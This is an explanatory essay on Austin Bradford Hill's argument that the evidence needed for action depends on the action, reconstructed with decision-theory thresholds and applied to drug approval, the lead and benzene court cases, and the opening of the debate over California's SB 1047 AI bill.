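# Bradford Hill on how much evidence action requires, and the dispute over when to regulate AI

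## What Hill argued in 1965

Austin Bradford Hill (1897–1991) was an English epidemiologist and statistician who helped bring statistical methods into medicine. He caught tuberculosis as a pilot in the First World War and, unable to train in medicine, took a degree in economics by correspondence. He became professor of medical statistics at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine in 1947. In January 1965, after retiring from that post, he gave an address on how to tell whether something in the environment causes a disease, and ended it by discussing when to act on the evidence. He said that science is always incomplete, but that this doesn't excuse anyone from acting on what they already know. He argued that how much they need to know first depends on what they propose to do and how much harm it would do if they were wrong.

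Hill knew the case of smoking best. Doll and Hill (1950) opened *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* with the rise in recorded lung cancer deaths in England and Wales, from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Hill had hired Richard Doll, a physician, to look for the cause. Kinlen (2005) recalls in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* that Doll had impressed Hill with his thoroughness in tracing the subjects of an earlier survey. They compared the past smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of matched controls and concluded that smoking was an important factor in the disease. The British health ministry did not unambiguously support the 1950 findings until June 1957, according to Berridge (2007) in *Medicine and the Public*. That same year Ronald Fisher, one of the most eminent statisticians of the century, began attacking the smoking research in print. *Causality and the Interpretation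 of Epidemiologic Evidence* traces Hill's 1965 address to the argument over causation that critics of that research started.

Hill delivered *The Environment and Disease* (1965) as an address on 14 January 1965, at the first meeting of the Royal Society of Medicine's new Section of Occupational Medicine, of which he was president. Most of the text, published in the society's *Proceedings*, describes nine viewpoints for judging whether an association between two things is causal, including the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, and whether more exposure brings more disease. Textbooks later turned the nine into a checklist called the "Bradford Hill criteria", although Hill had said in the address that he did not believe in hard-and-fast rules of evidence and that none of the nine was indispensable.

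Hill brought up action well before the last section of his address. He declined at the start to discuss the philosophy of causation and said the decisive question for preventive medicine is whether changing some feature of the environment will change how often the disease occurs. Finding out how the change works may take a great deal of research, but he said action need not always wait for the results. The whole causal chain may need unravelling, or "a few links may suffice".

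His best example was a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, among about a thousand workers and pensioners, sixteen died of lung cancer and eleven of cancer of the nasal sinuses. At national death rates, the expected numbers were one and less than one. Nobody had identified the substance responsible. But the refinery had happened to change its process in 1923, before anyone suspected a hazard, and no man who started work after that year had developed cancer of the nose. Hill doubted that anyone in his audience would hesitate to call this proof of a grave industrial hazard. He made a similar point with the London cholera epidemic of 1854. John Snow counted 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with sewage-polluted water by one company, against 5 per 10,000 supplied with clean water by its rival. Robert Koch's work on the cholera bacterium came some thirty years later, but Hill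 thought the delay did not really weaken Snow's case.

### "The Case for Action"

Hill's closing section, "The Case for Action", runs to about 350 words. He begins by conceding that in real life, people who pass from association to causation will have to consider what follows from their decision. On scientific grounds, he said, they should do no such thing. They should judge the evidence on its merits, independently of "what hangs upon it - or who hangs because of it".

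An American committee had just worked under a rule of this kind. In 1961, four health associations wrote to President Kennedy that the evidence against smoking already warranted government intervention. The administration hesitated, and the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, appointed ten experts to review the data. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006), in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, note that Terry's committee was to assess the nature and size of the hazard without recommending policy. Campaigners saw the review as another delay. The committee's 1964 report found that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and Hill drew on it repeatedly in his address.

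After setting the scientific judgment apart, Hill turned to what he called a more practical sense of the question. The object in occupational medicine is usually to act, and doctors who find the cause of a harm will want to intervene to reduce death or disease. He said this wish to intervene almost inevitably leads to "differential standards before we convict". The metaphor comes from the courts, and English courts do require less proof to order a defendant to pay damages than to send one to prison. Hill was proposing that the evidence threshold, meaning how strong the evidence must be to justify a given action, should depend on the action. Philosophers have disputed whether a scientist can judge the evidence without regard to the consequences, and Hill's own wording is slightly ambiguous here, since "convict" could refer either to the finding of cause or to the measure that follows it.

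He gave three cases, in rising order of the evidence they call for.

Hill said that "relatively slight evidence" might be enough to restrict a drug for early-morning sickness in pregnant women. If inferring causation from association turned out to be wrong, he said, no great harm would follow, and "the good lady and the pharmaceutical industry will doubtless survive."

Hill argued that "fair evidence" might justify action on an apparent occupational hazard. For example, a factory might replace a probably carcinogenic oil with a non-carcinogenic one. The change would affect a limited environment and do no great injustice if the suspicion were wrong.

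Hill wanted "very strong evidence" before anyone made people burn a fuel they disliked at home, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they liked.

The first of these alludes to thalidomide, a sedative that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women, often for morning sickness, and that caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs. Hill did not name it in the closing section, but Rosner (2015), a historian of public health writing in *The Milbank Quarterly*, takes the morning-sickness example as "undoubtedly" a reference to the disaster. It is hard to think what else an audience of doctors in 1965 would have had in mind. Hill did name thalidomide a page earlier, under analogy, the last of his nine viewpoints. Given the effects of thalidomide and of rubella (German measles, which also damages the unborn child), he said, doctors would surely accept slighter evidence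 against another drug or virus in pregnancy.

In both passages Hill accepts weaker evidence, but for different reasons. Under "Analogy", a known disaster makes the next suspicion more believable, so less new evidence is needed to reach the same degree of belief. In "The Case for Action", a lower degree of belief is enough to act on, because a mistake would do little harm. A regulator who restricted a new pregnancy drug soon after thalidomide could have relied on either argument or both, but only the second depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

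Hill asked for very strong evidence in his top class, but he repeated "emphatically" that this does not mean crossing every "t", or crossing swords with every critic, before acting. He had already answered one sort of critic when discussing smoking. The death rate from lung cancer was nine to ten times as high in cigarette smokers as in non-smokers, and twenty to thirty times as high in heavy smokers. Hill argued that if some other feature of life explained these differences, it would have to be so closely linked to smoking that researchers should easily find it. If they could not, he thought himself entitled to reject the "armchair critic" who says that such a feature may still exist.

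Hill then argued more generally that all scientific work is incomplete, and that new knowledge may overturn or modify any of it. He said this does not entitle anyone to ignore present knowledge, or to put off "the action that it appears to demand". Others had already made this point in the dispute over smoking. Parascandola and colleagues quote a 1959 review by leading American epidemiologists and statisticians, who accepted that the subject was open to further study but rejected the idea that nobody may assess what is known until the last piece of evidence is in. They wrote that such a doctrine "would be a novel one for science".

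The 1959 reviewers defended the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer. Hill accepted that conclusion and added a sliding scale, in which the strength of evidence needed depends on the measure taken in response.

### Half of the balance

Hill ranks his three cases only by the consequences of a false alarm, which means acting against a hazard that turns out not to be real. He says a false alarm would do no great harm in the case of the drug and not too much injustice in the case of the oil. For fuel, cigarettes and food, he only implies the consequences, through what people like and dislike. He never describes the harm from a miss, which means failing to act against a hazard that turns out to be real.

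Hill did care about missing real hazards, and his argument starts from the assumption that doctors want to reduce death and disease. But he treated that wish as the same for every hazard. Taken literally, his scale would require as much evidence to withdraw a drug suspected of causing a mild rash as to withdraw one suspected of causing babies to be born without arms, provided that patients could do without either drug equally well. Hill can hardly have believed that. His stated reason for restricting the morning-sickness drug was that the woman and the manufacturer would get over it. Rosner, retelling the case, adds that the risk is great even if the chance is slight, but doesn't mention that Hill left this out. It is a good reason to restrict the drug, and probably the one most of Hill's audience would have given.

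Smoking shows how much the omission matters. Earlier in the address, Hill reported yearly death rates from lung cancer among British doctors: 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers and 2.27 per 1,000 for those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. If smoking is the cause, that is about 2.2 extra deaths a year from lung cancer alone for every thousand heavy smokers. According to Kinlen, 80% of British men smoked in 1950. Smoking was therefore among the gravest hazards Hill discussed, judged by the harm of failing to act, and anyone who counted that harm would have required less evidence for acting. Hill instead put forcing people to stop smoking in the class of actions that required the strongest evidence, along with banning butter.

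Hill asked for the strongest evidence on smoking because of the measure he imagined, in which adults in their own homes would be "made" to give up something they enjoy. He did not think the evidence was weak. The Surgeon General's committee had found the association between smoking and lung cancer in 29 retrospective and 7 prospective inquiries, and Hill cited the count as a model of consistency. But he never said whether the evidence on lung cancer was already strong enough to justify compulsion, and he offered no evidence on fats and sugar.

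Hardly anyone in authority was proposing compulsion. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for senior doctors, had suggested public education, limits on tobacco advertising and on sales to children, higher taxes, information on tar and nicotine, restrictions on smoking in public places, and clinics for smokers who wanted to stop. According to Berridge, Lord Hailsham, the minister in charge of the government's response, told the tobacco manufacturers that the government accepted the scientific case but opposed compulsion. It also wanted to avoid steps that would create pressure for similar measures against alcohol, and even against foods like chocolate. Hill had a similar worry, and sugar was among his examples. In 1965 the government banned cigarette advertisements on television, which left people free to smoke.

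Hill's scale could include all of these measures, although he placed none of them on it. It sets an evidence threshold for each action, not for each hazard. The same evidence about cigarettes could be ample for a warning, sufficient for an advertising ban and too thin for a prohibition, so someone could support the warning and oppose the prohibition without contradicting themselves about the science.

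### The 8.30 train

Hill ended the address with a joke. The Victorian poet Robert Browning had asked whether the world might end tonight. Hill agreed that it might, but said that most people, "on available evidence", still get ready to catch the 8.30 the next morning.

The remark about the commuter comes straight after the lines about incomplete knowledge, so it reads most naturally as a last answer to the critics. On this reading, the commuter is the health official who acts on the available evidence, and the end of the world is the surprise result that a critic can always say may be coming. Such a result might overturn what doctors believe today, but sensible people still plan by what they know.

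Out of context, the joke can be read as a warning against letting the bare possibility of doom govern what we do, since people rightly catch their train even though nobody can rule out a catastrophe. Someone who quotes it this way is usually arguing against a precaution, though Hill had just been arguing against delay.

The context favours the first reading, but the second is not a distortion. Both rest on the words "available evidence", and a person who acts on the available evidence will ignore a danger that has no evidence behind it. The joke is little help when there is some evidence of danger. It also leaves out precautions that might work, such as changing the oil in a factory, because the commuter could not save the world by missing the 8.30.

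### The neglected page and a half

Readers took the nine viewpoints from the address and mostly ignored the rest. Phillips and Goodman wrote *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* (2004) to draw attention to its "seldom-cited last page and a half". Those pages cover "The Case for Action" and the passage before it, in which Hill complained that researchers relied too heavily on tests of statistical significance, which show how easily chance alone could produce a result. He recalled his own study of Lancashire cotton workers, who suffered over three times as much respiratory illness in the dusty cardrooms as elsewhere in the mills. Its 36 tables included no significance tests because the differences were too clear to need them.

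Phillips and Goodman read the two passages as one argument: researchers who use statistical significance to decide when to act are letting a convention about chance settle a question that should depend on gains and losses. They conclude that believing a causal relationship exists is not enough to justify acting on it, and that being uncertain whether it exists is not enough to justify doing nothing. They call the second point perhaps the most important unlearned lesson in health decisions. If there is a 50-50 chance that an easily replaced chemical is harmful, they think officials should be free to ban it without waiting for more certainty. They are equally critical of precautionary principles, which allow or require protective action before anyone has proved a hazard. In their view, demanding proof of safety repeats the mistake of demanding proof of harm, with the default reversed.

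They also saw the weakness of the morning-sickness example. Hill had dismissed the women's preferences and asserted without support that no great harm was at stake, even though a drug that relieves severe nausea has value for someone who suffers from it.

Phillips and Goodman warn that it would be "reading too much into the text" to credit Hill with modern decision theory, the formal method of choosing between actions by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. The field was young in 1965, and Hill used none of its vocabulary. Even so, their summary of his lesson, that policies with a net benefit should go ahead without statistical proof, is more complete than anything in the address. They also observe that keeping the status quo is a decision, which follows easily from Hill's refusal to let people postpone action. But the weighing of misses against false alarms comes from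 Phillips and Goodman, Rosner, and the reader.

Phillips had financial ties to the tobacco industry, which matters in a paper about how much evidence should precede restrictions. According to TobaccoTactics' *Carl V Phillips*, a critical profile, the U.S. Smokeless Tobacco Company paid him more than $20,000 as an expert witness in 2002, and he took a $1.5 million grant from the company to the University of Alberta in 2005. In *You might as well smoke* (2005), Phillips, Wang and Guenzel disclosed litigation fees from the company and an unrestricted gift from it to the Center for Philosophy, Health, and Policy Sciences, a research institute that Phillips directed and that is also listed as an affiliation on the paper about Hill. The disclosure doesn't date the gift, so it may have come before or after the paper about Hill appeared in October 2004. In August 2004, Phillips had declared no competing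 interests in *Publication bias in situ*.

None of this shows that a tobacco company paid for Phillips and Goodman's reading of Hill. An author with such ties does have a reason to dwell on what consumers lose through restrictions, and Phillips and Goodman complain about a banned decongestant and about dietary advice that ignores the pleasure of eating. But their central lesson, that missing proof is no excuse for waiting, hardly suits a cigarette maker. Rosner, who stresses the harm of failing to act, testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over industrial pollution. Each reading emphasizes the side of Hill's balance that its author's outside work would suggest, and readers can check both against Hill's original passage, which is only 350 words long.

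Governments deciding whether to regulate AI face the kind of choice Hill described. The evidence of catastrophic danger is incomplete, and the possible measures range from paperwork to a halt in development. Hill wrote nothing about AI, but under his argument governments would ask how much evidence each measure needs instead of whether anyone has proved the danger. Anyone who uses his argument also has to account for the harm of failing to act on a real danger, which he left out.

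## How the costs of error set the evidence needed

Once we put the harm of missing a real hazard back into Hill's argument, we can derive a rule for when to act with a few lines of algebra. The algebra comes from decision theory, so the rule is a reconstruction of Hill's position, and he might have disliked parts of it.

Suppose officials suspect a hazard and are deciding whether to act against it. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Each cost is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been under the right choice. M therefore excludes any harm that would have happened even if officials had acted.

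Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Acting is better when

(1 − p)F < pM

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and so officials should act when

p > F/(F + M)

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability. Acting has the lower expected cost when the probability of a real hazard is above this threshold, which equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, it rises to 90%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so officials can use the rule without measuring either mistake in money or lives, provided they can say how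 many times worse one is than the other.

Phillips and Goodman give the example of a chemical with a 50-50 chance of being harmful. A ban is the better choice if banning a harmless chemical would do less damage than allowing a harmful one, which is usually true when the chemical is easy to replace.

### When the precaution costs the same either way

Many precautions cost the same whether or not the hazard is real. A factory that switches to a different oil pays for the new oil either way. For a measure like this, let C be its cost, L the loss a real hazard causes if nobody acts, and e the share of that loss the measure prevents.

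Officials who act pay C for certain and still face the part of the loss that the measure doesn't prevent, so their expected cost is C + p(1 − e)L. If they do nothing, their expected cost is pL. Acting is better when C is less than peL, which means

p > C/(eL)

This is the same rule in different notation. A false alarm wastes the cost of the measure, so F = C. A miss forfeits protection worth eL but saves the cost C, so M = eL − C. The sum F + M is therefore eL, and F/(F + M) equals C/(eL).

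The cost-loss version shows what a measure has to achieve to be worth taking. If C is larger than eL, the threshold is above 100%, and the measure isn't worth taking even if everyone agrees that the hazard is real. For Hill's commuter, e is zero because missing the 8.30 wouldn't stop the world from ending, so no probability of that happening would justify missing the train.

Weather forecasters have used a version of this model since the 1960s, usually assuming that protection works completely. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) illustrates it with a hazard like frost that strikes on one day in thirty. Protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, so the threshold for protecting is a 10% probability of frost. Without a forecast, the probability on any day is about 3%, so the best policy is never to protect.

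### From probability to evidence

Hill spoke of slight, fair and very strong evidence. A threshold probability doesn't by itself measure evidence, because how probable people think a hazard is also depends on what they thought before they saw the evidence. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, separates the strength of the evidence from that earlier belief. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19.

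Under Bayes' theorem, the odds people should give a hazard after seeing the evidence are their prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hazard is real than if it is not. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Dividing the first inequality above by M and by 1 − p shows that acting is better when the odds of a real hazard exceed F/M. So the evidence is strong enough to justify acting when

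likelihood ratio > (F/M) ÷ prior odds

The evidence threshold rises with the cost of a false alarm and falls with the cost of a miss and with people's prior suspicion. This is the closest the algebra comes to Hill's "differential standards".

Stephenson derives the same condition for weather warnings. In the frost example, F/M is 1/9 and the prior odds are 1 to 29, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 29/9, or about 3.2. A grower does better by heeding the warnings than by never protecting the crop only if a warning is more than about 3.2 times as likely on a day with frost as on a day without.

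### Hill's cases with numbers

The numbers below are invented. Doctors start out thinking each hazard has a 5% chance of being real. The ratios show how bad one mistake is compared with the other, and they roughly match Hill's descriptions. The last row repeats the cigarette case with a miss that is a hundred times as bad.

| Action | Cost of false alarm : cost of miss | Threshold probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
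|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the morning-sickness drug | 1 : 99 | 1% | 0.19 (already met) |
| Replace the factory oil | 1 : 4 | 20% | 4.75 |
| Make people give up cigarettes | 9 : 1 | 90% | 171 |
| Make people give up cigarettes, with a costlier miss | 9 : 100 | about 8% | 1.71 |

The drug's 5% starting chance of causing birth defects is above the threshold for restricting it before anyone does a study. Restricting it would still be the better choice even after doctors saw evidence that was five times as probable for a harmless drug as for a harmful one. Hill did ask for slight evidence, but this example requires none because it starts from a high level of suspicion for a drug that nobody has studied. A doctor who had recently seen the effects of thalidomide might have been that suspicious. For a drug that starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing birth defects, the likelihood ratio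 would have to be about 10 to justify restricting it.

The result also depends on Hill's claim that a false alarm would do no great harm. Phillips and Goodman objected that the drug might relieve severe nausea. If it does, a false alarm might do ten times as much harm, which would raise the threshold probability to about 9%. Doctors starting from 5% would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Phillips and Goodman also note the irony that Bendectin, a popular drug for morning sickness, was later withdrawn and then rehabilitated.

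For the oil, the evidence has to raise the odds from 1:19 to 1:4. One reasonably good study might do that, which seems to fit what Hill meant by "fair evidence".

Likelihood ratios from separate studies multiply, so five studies with a ratio of 3 each would give 243, more than the 171 needed for cigarettes. The multiplication is valid only if the studies don't share a flaw. In Hill's example of a shared flaw, researchers ask patients admitted for ulcer surgery about recent upsets at home, and compare them with patients admitted for hernia surgery. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he may put off a hernia operation. The ulcer patients will then report more upsets even if upsets don't cause ulcers, and repeating the study exactly will never reveal the mistake. Hill therefore gave most weight to similar results reached in quite different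 ways.

The last row of the table shows how much Hill's ranking depends on the harm done by a miss, which he left out. Making a miss a hundred times as harmful lowers the threshold probability for compulsion from 90% to about 8%, and the likelihood ratio needed from 171 to less than 2. Compulsion over cigarettes then requires less evidence than changing the type of oil used in a factory, even though the studies and the smokers' loss of freedom are the same.

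Neither ratio for cigarettes is obviously right. At 9 to 1, wrongly forcing people to stop smoking is nine times as bad as letting a real cause of lung cancer go on killing them, which is hard to reconcile with the death rates Hill himself reported. But compulsion would also have done great harm if the suspicion had been wrong, since most British men smoked, and anyone who puts a very high value on personal freedom can raise F as well as M. With the oil at 1 to 4, Hill's order holds as long as wrongful compulsion is more than a quarter as bad as a miss. People can reasonably disagree about whether it is, and the rule makes it clear that this is the point in dispute.

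The cost-loss version explains why a warning and a ban on cigarettes need different amounts of evidence. In the units of the last row, compulsion costs 9 and prevents a loss of 109 if smoking is harmful. Suppose a printed warning costs only 0.1 and prevents a tenth as much loss, because most smokers ignore it. Its threshold probability is 0.1/10.9, or about 0.9%. Although the warning is much less effective than compulsion, it needs far less evidence because its cost is so much lower.

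Officials who could issue a warning should compare compulsion with the warning, not with doing nothing. Moving from a warning to compulsion costs an extra 8.9 and prevents an extra 98.1 in harm, so it is worth doing only if the probability of harm is above about 9.1%, compared with 8.3% if there were no warning. The difference is small with these numbers, but it would be larger if the warning worked better. If a cheap measure prevented most of the harm, a ban could add very little.

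### Weighing errors in statistics and medicine

Statisticians had discussed the balance between the two mistakes long before Hill's address. In 1933, Neyman and Pearson pointed out in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* that a person testing a hypothesis can reject it when it is true or accept it when it is false. If the hypothesis is that a substance is harmless, the first mistake is a false alarm and the second is a miss. They compared the problem to one the mathematician Laplace had studied, of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict a prisoner. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger that released criminals pose to the community, and on current ethical views about punishment.

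Hill used the same metaphor of criminal conviction thirty-two years later. But he left out the cost of failing to convict the guilty, which Neyman and Pearson had counted as the danger from released criminals.

Neyman and Pearson did not combine the costs into a threshold. They doubted that a test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true, so they looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep mistakes rare in the long run. Their main result is that, in a choice between two fully specified hypotheses, acting whenever the likelihood ratio passes a fixed value gives the fewest misses for a given rate of false alarms. The mathematics doesn't determine that value, and they left the choice to the investigator. The investigator could use the rule F/(F + M), but it requires a prior probability, which Neyman and Pearson wanted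 to do without.

Researchers mostly adopted a conventional cut-off instead, and so came to rely on significance tests in the way that Hill complained about.

The most direct counterpart to the reconstructed rule comes from medicine, where the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis should treat the patient. They compared B, the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, with H, the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(H + B). This is the same as F/(F + M), with the harm of needless treatment as F, the false alarm, and the lost benefit as M, the miss.

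Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat, and Pauker and Kassirer added this option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Their model has two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. A test has risks and can be wrong, and it is useful only if its result could change what the doctor does.

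In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) call the model one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but report that doctors have not used it widely. Its thresholds have usually looked implausibly different from the ones at which doctors treat. The paper suggests two explanations, and both apply outside medicine.

One is that people misapply the model by counting the same risk twice. After a patient has had a blood clot in a vein, for example, doctors may continue with drugs that prevent further clots but can cause serious bleeding. If "having the disease" means having another clot, the probability of disease and the harm that the treatment prevents are the same thing. A doctor who enters it in both places gets a threshold that is too high. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the patient's predisposition to clots as certain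 and asking how high the risk of another clot must be. This threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the share of clots that it prevents. With invented numbers, if treatment prevents 80% of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients, and a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of another clot is above 2.5%.

The same mistake is possible with any hazard. Officials have to decide whether p is the probability that something can cause harm or the probability that it will, and then define L to match. If p is the probability that a drug can cause birth defects, L is the number of defects expected if it can. If p already includes the chance that a defect occurs, L must not include that chance again.

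The other explanation is that the model did not explicitly include patients' own values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight to the formula to account for them. In the invented example, a patient who dreads bleeding twice as much as another clot has a threshold of 5% instead of 2.5%. Two patients with identical medical facts can therefore reach different decisions without either making a mistake.

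### Significance levels for new drugs

Regulators who approve drugs make both kinds of mistake, and by one calculation the best balance between them depends on the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conventionally requires a clinical trial with a significance level of 2.5%, so a drug that does nothing has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the level that would minimize the expected harm to patients, disease by disease. For pancreatic cancer the best level was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the standard. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, which is stricter than the standard.

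Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in detail in a working paper with the same title. Here a false alarm is approving a drug that doesn't work, and a miss is rejecting one that does. They assumed that a useless drug has side effects, and set the harm per patient of approving one at 0.07, the average harm from medical treatment in the United States, on a scale where 0 is perfect health and 1 is death. For the harm per patient of rejecting an effective drug, they used the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and years lived with disability. The severity was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

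They then assumed that, before the trial, each drug was as likely to work as not, and added the harm caused by the trial. Patients in the trial may take a useless drug with side effects, and a larger trial delays an effective drug for everyone else. They searched for the trial size and significance level that together gave the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, this was a trial with 1,027 patients in each group and a significance level of 27.9%. For prostate cancer, it was 2,414 patients in each group and a level of 1.2%. They did the same for 25 leading causes of death, and the best level was above 2.5% for 20 of them, including cirrhosis of the liver at 16.6%.

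A significance level of 27.9% means that a useless drug has a 27.9% chance of passing, not that the regulator should approve a drug with a 27.9% chance of working. The threshold probability for approval is F/(F + M), which is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.71), or about 9%, for a pancreatic cancer drug and about 58% for a prostate cancer drug. If the regulator starts from even odds, it should approve the pancreatic cancer drug even if the trial result is several times more probable for a useless drug than for an effective one.

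That conclusion is less secure than the arithmetic. Montazerhodjat and Lo counted the full severity of the disease as the harm of rejecting an effective drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone. This sets e to 1 in the cost-loss version, and few cancer drugs are nearly that effective. If an effective drug would remove only a tenth of the harm from pancreatic cancer, the threshold probability rises from 9% to about 50%, which removes most of the case for a looser standard. They also used the same side-effect figure for every disease, although cancer drugs are often more toxic than others.

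Their objection to a single standard still holds despite these problems. They note that the conventional levels came to clinical trials from manufacturing, where the loss from throwing away a good product has little to do with the harm of denying a dying patient a drug that works. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the FDA can accept a higher risk that a drug is ineffective when seriously ill people have run out of other treatments, but it does so case by case and has trouble explaining why the rules differ. An explicit calculation would be easier to explain, and critics could see which number to dispute.

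### Lead and benzene in American courts

American courts have had to decide how much evidence the law requires before an agency may act, and they reached different answers in two leading cases four years apart.

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in steps over five years. The law allowed it to regulate fuel additives that "will endanger the public health". Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous at high concentrations or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also take in lead from food, and some children eat flakes of old lead paint. Lead in the blood does the same harm whatever its source, so it was virtually impossible to isolate the harm done by gasoline. The manufacturers of lead additives argued that the agency needed proof of actual harm.

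The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority reasoned that to endanger means to threaten harm, and that a hurricane can endanger a town it never hits. It concluded that a law against endangering people is precautionary, and that the agency could therefore act on a significant risk. It also held that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a small chance of a great harm may count as much as a large chance of a small one.

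This is close to the product pL in the cost-loss version. The definition of danger omits the cost of acting, whereas Hill's scale omits the cost of failing to act when the harm is real.

The benzene case concerned a chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had not found that exposure at 10 parts per million had ever caused leukemia. Its policy was to presume that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

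The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, but no opinion had a majority. Four justices held that the agency must first find that a workplace poses a significant risk that a change in practices could reduce. Three of the four added that the agency must show this to be more likely than not. They said it did not need anything approaching scientific certainty and did not have to wait for workers to die.

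"More likely than not" sets the threshold at a probability of 50%, which is the value of F/(F + M) when the two mistakes are equally bad. The justices applied this threshold regardless of what the measure would cost. An agency that thinks there is a 30% chance that an exposure is gravely dangerous can't meet it, even if the remedy costs almost nothing. Under the lead decision, the gravity of the harm might make up for the lower probability.

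In practice the two tests are more alike than this suggests. The benzene test requires that a significant risk more likely than not exists, and a risk can be significant even if most of the people exposed will never be harmed. The justices suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might qualify. The two courts were also interpreting different laws. The lead decision depended on the meaning of the word "endanger", and the benzene decision on a requirement that standards be "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safety.

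The four justices who required a finding of significant risk did not decide whether the benefits of a limit must also bear a reasonable relation to its costs. One of them, Justice Lewis Powell, would have required that. His view is the closest to the full rule of any in the two cases, because he would have weighed the cost of the measure against the harm it was likely to prevent.

### What the rule assumes

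The rule requires a starting probability that people are willing to use. The 5% in Hill's cases was invented, and the evidence needed depends heavily on it. If compulsion over cigarettes requires odds of 9 to 1, someone who starts at 20% needs a likelihood ratio of 36, and someone who starts at 1% needs 891. They could agree about every study and about how bad each mistake would be, and still disagree about whether the evidence is enough. Past records can settle the starting probability for a familiar hazard such as frost, but there are none for a hazard that has never occurred. In that case, a rough idea of whether the probability is far above or far below the threshold may be more useful than a precise threshold.

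Dividing F by M also requires putting both costs on a common scale. A false alarm over cigarettes deprives smokers of a pleasure and manufacturers of profits, while a miss kills people. Different people often bear the two costs. Montazerhodjat and Lo remark that a patient dying of pancreatic cancer may care less about dangerous side effects than a drug company whose shareholders would pay for the lawsuits. Hill wrote of "injustice" when he discussed the oil. An injustice may be more than a cost, and a large M won't persuade someone who thinks officials have no right to compel adults for their own good.

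Comparing expected losses also treats one loss of a thousand as no worse than a thousand losses of one. People who could be ruined by the single large loss have reason to disagree. In Stephenson's frost example, a forecaster who wants the lowest average loss should tolerate false alarms on 8% of frost-free days, while one who wants to limit losses in the worst months should tolerate them on 23%. The difference grows as the hazard becomes rarer. Averages are especially hard to trust when a vast loss is multiplied by a tiny probability, because a small change in the guessed probability can reverse the conclusion.

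Finally, the rule compares only acting now with never acting. Pauker and Kassirer's doctor can order a test first, and officials can often wait for better evidence. Waiting may be better than either choice if the hazard does little damage in the meantime and officials can still act later.

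## The case for waiting until AI harm is demonstrated

Most people who want governments to hold off regulating AI ask legislators to avoid costly rules until someone has shown that AI systems can cause large-scale harm, or at least until researchers understand the danger well enough to write a rule that targets it. Few of them say there is nothing to fear. Much of the argument dates from a 2024 fight over a California bill. Its best-known defenders include a senior Democrat in Congress, a venture capitalist and two Princeton computer scientists. They disagree on some points, and some have since changed their emphasis.

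### The fight over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon. Whether a model was covered depended on how much computation and money went into building it. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee the covered models.

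Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that she supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties or new weapons (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was ample evidence that AI was already causing discrimination and spreading misinformation. She also objected that the bill relied on tests nobody had yet developed, since developers had no standard way to find out whether a system could cause the harms the bill described. For the lack of evidence, she cited a paper on openly released models whose first author, Sayash Kapoor, is one of the two Princeton computer scientists.

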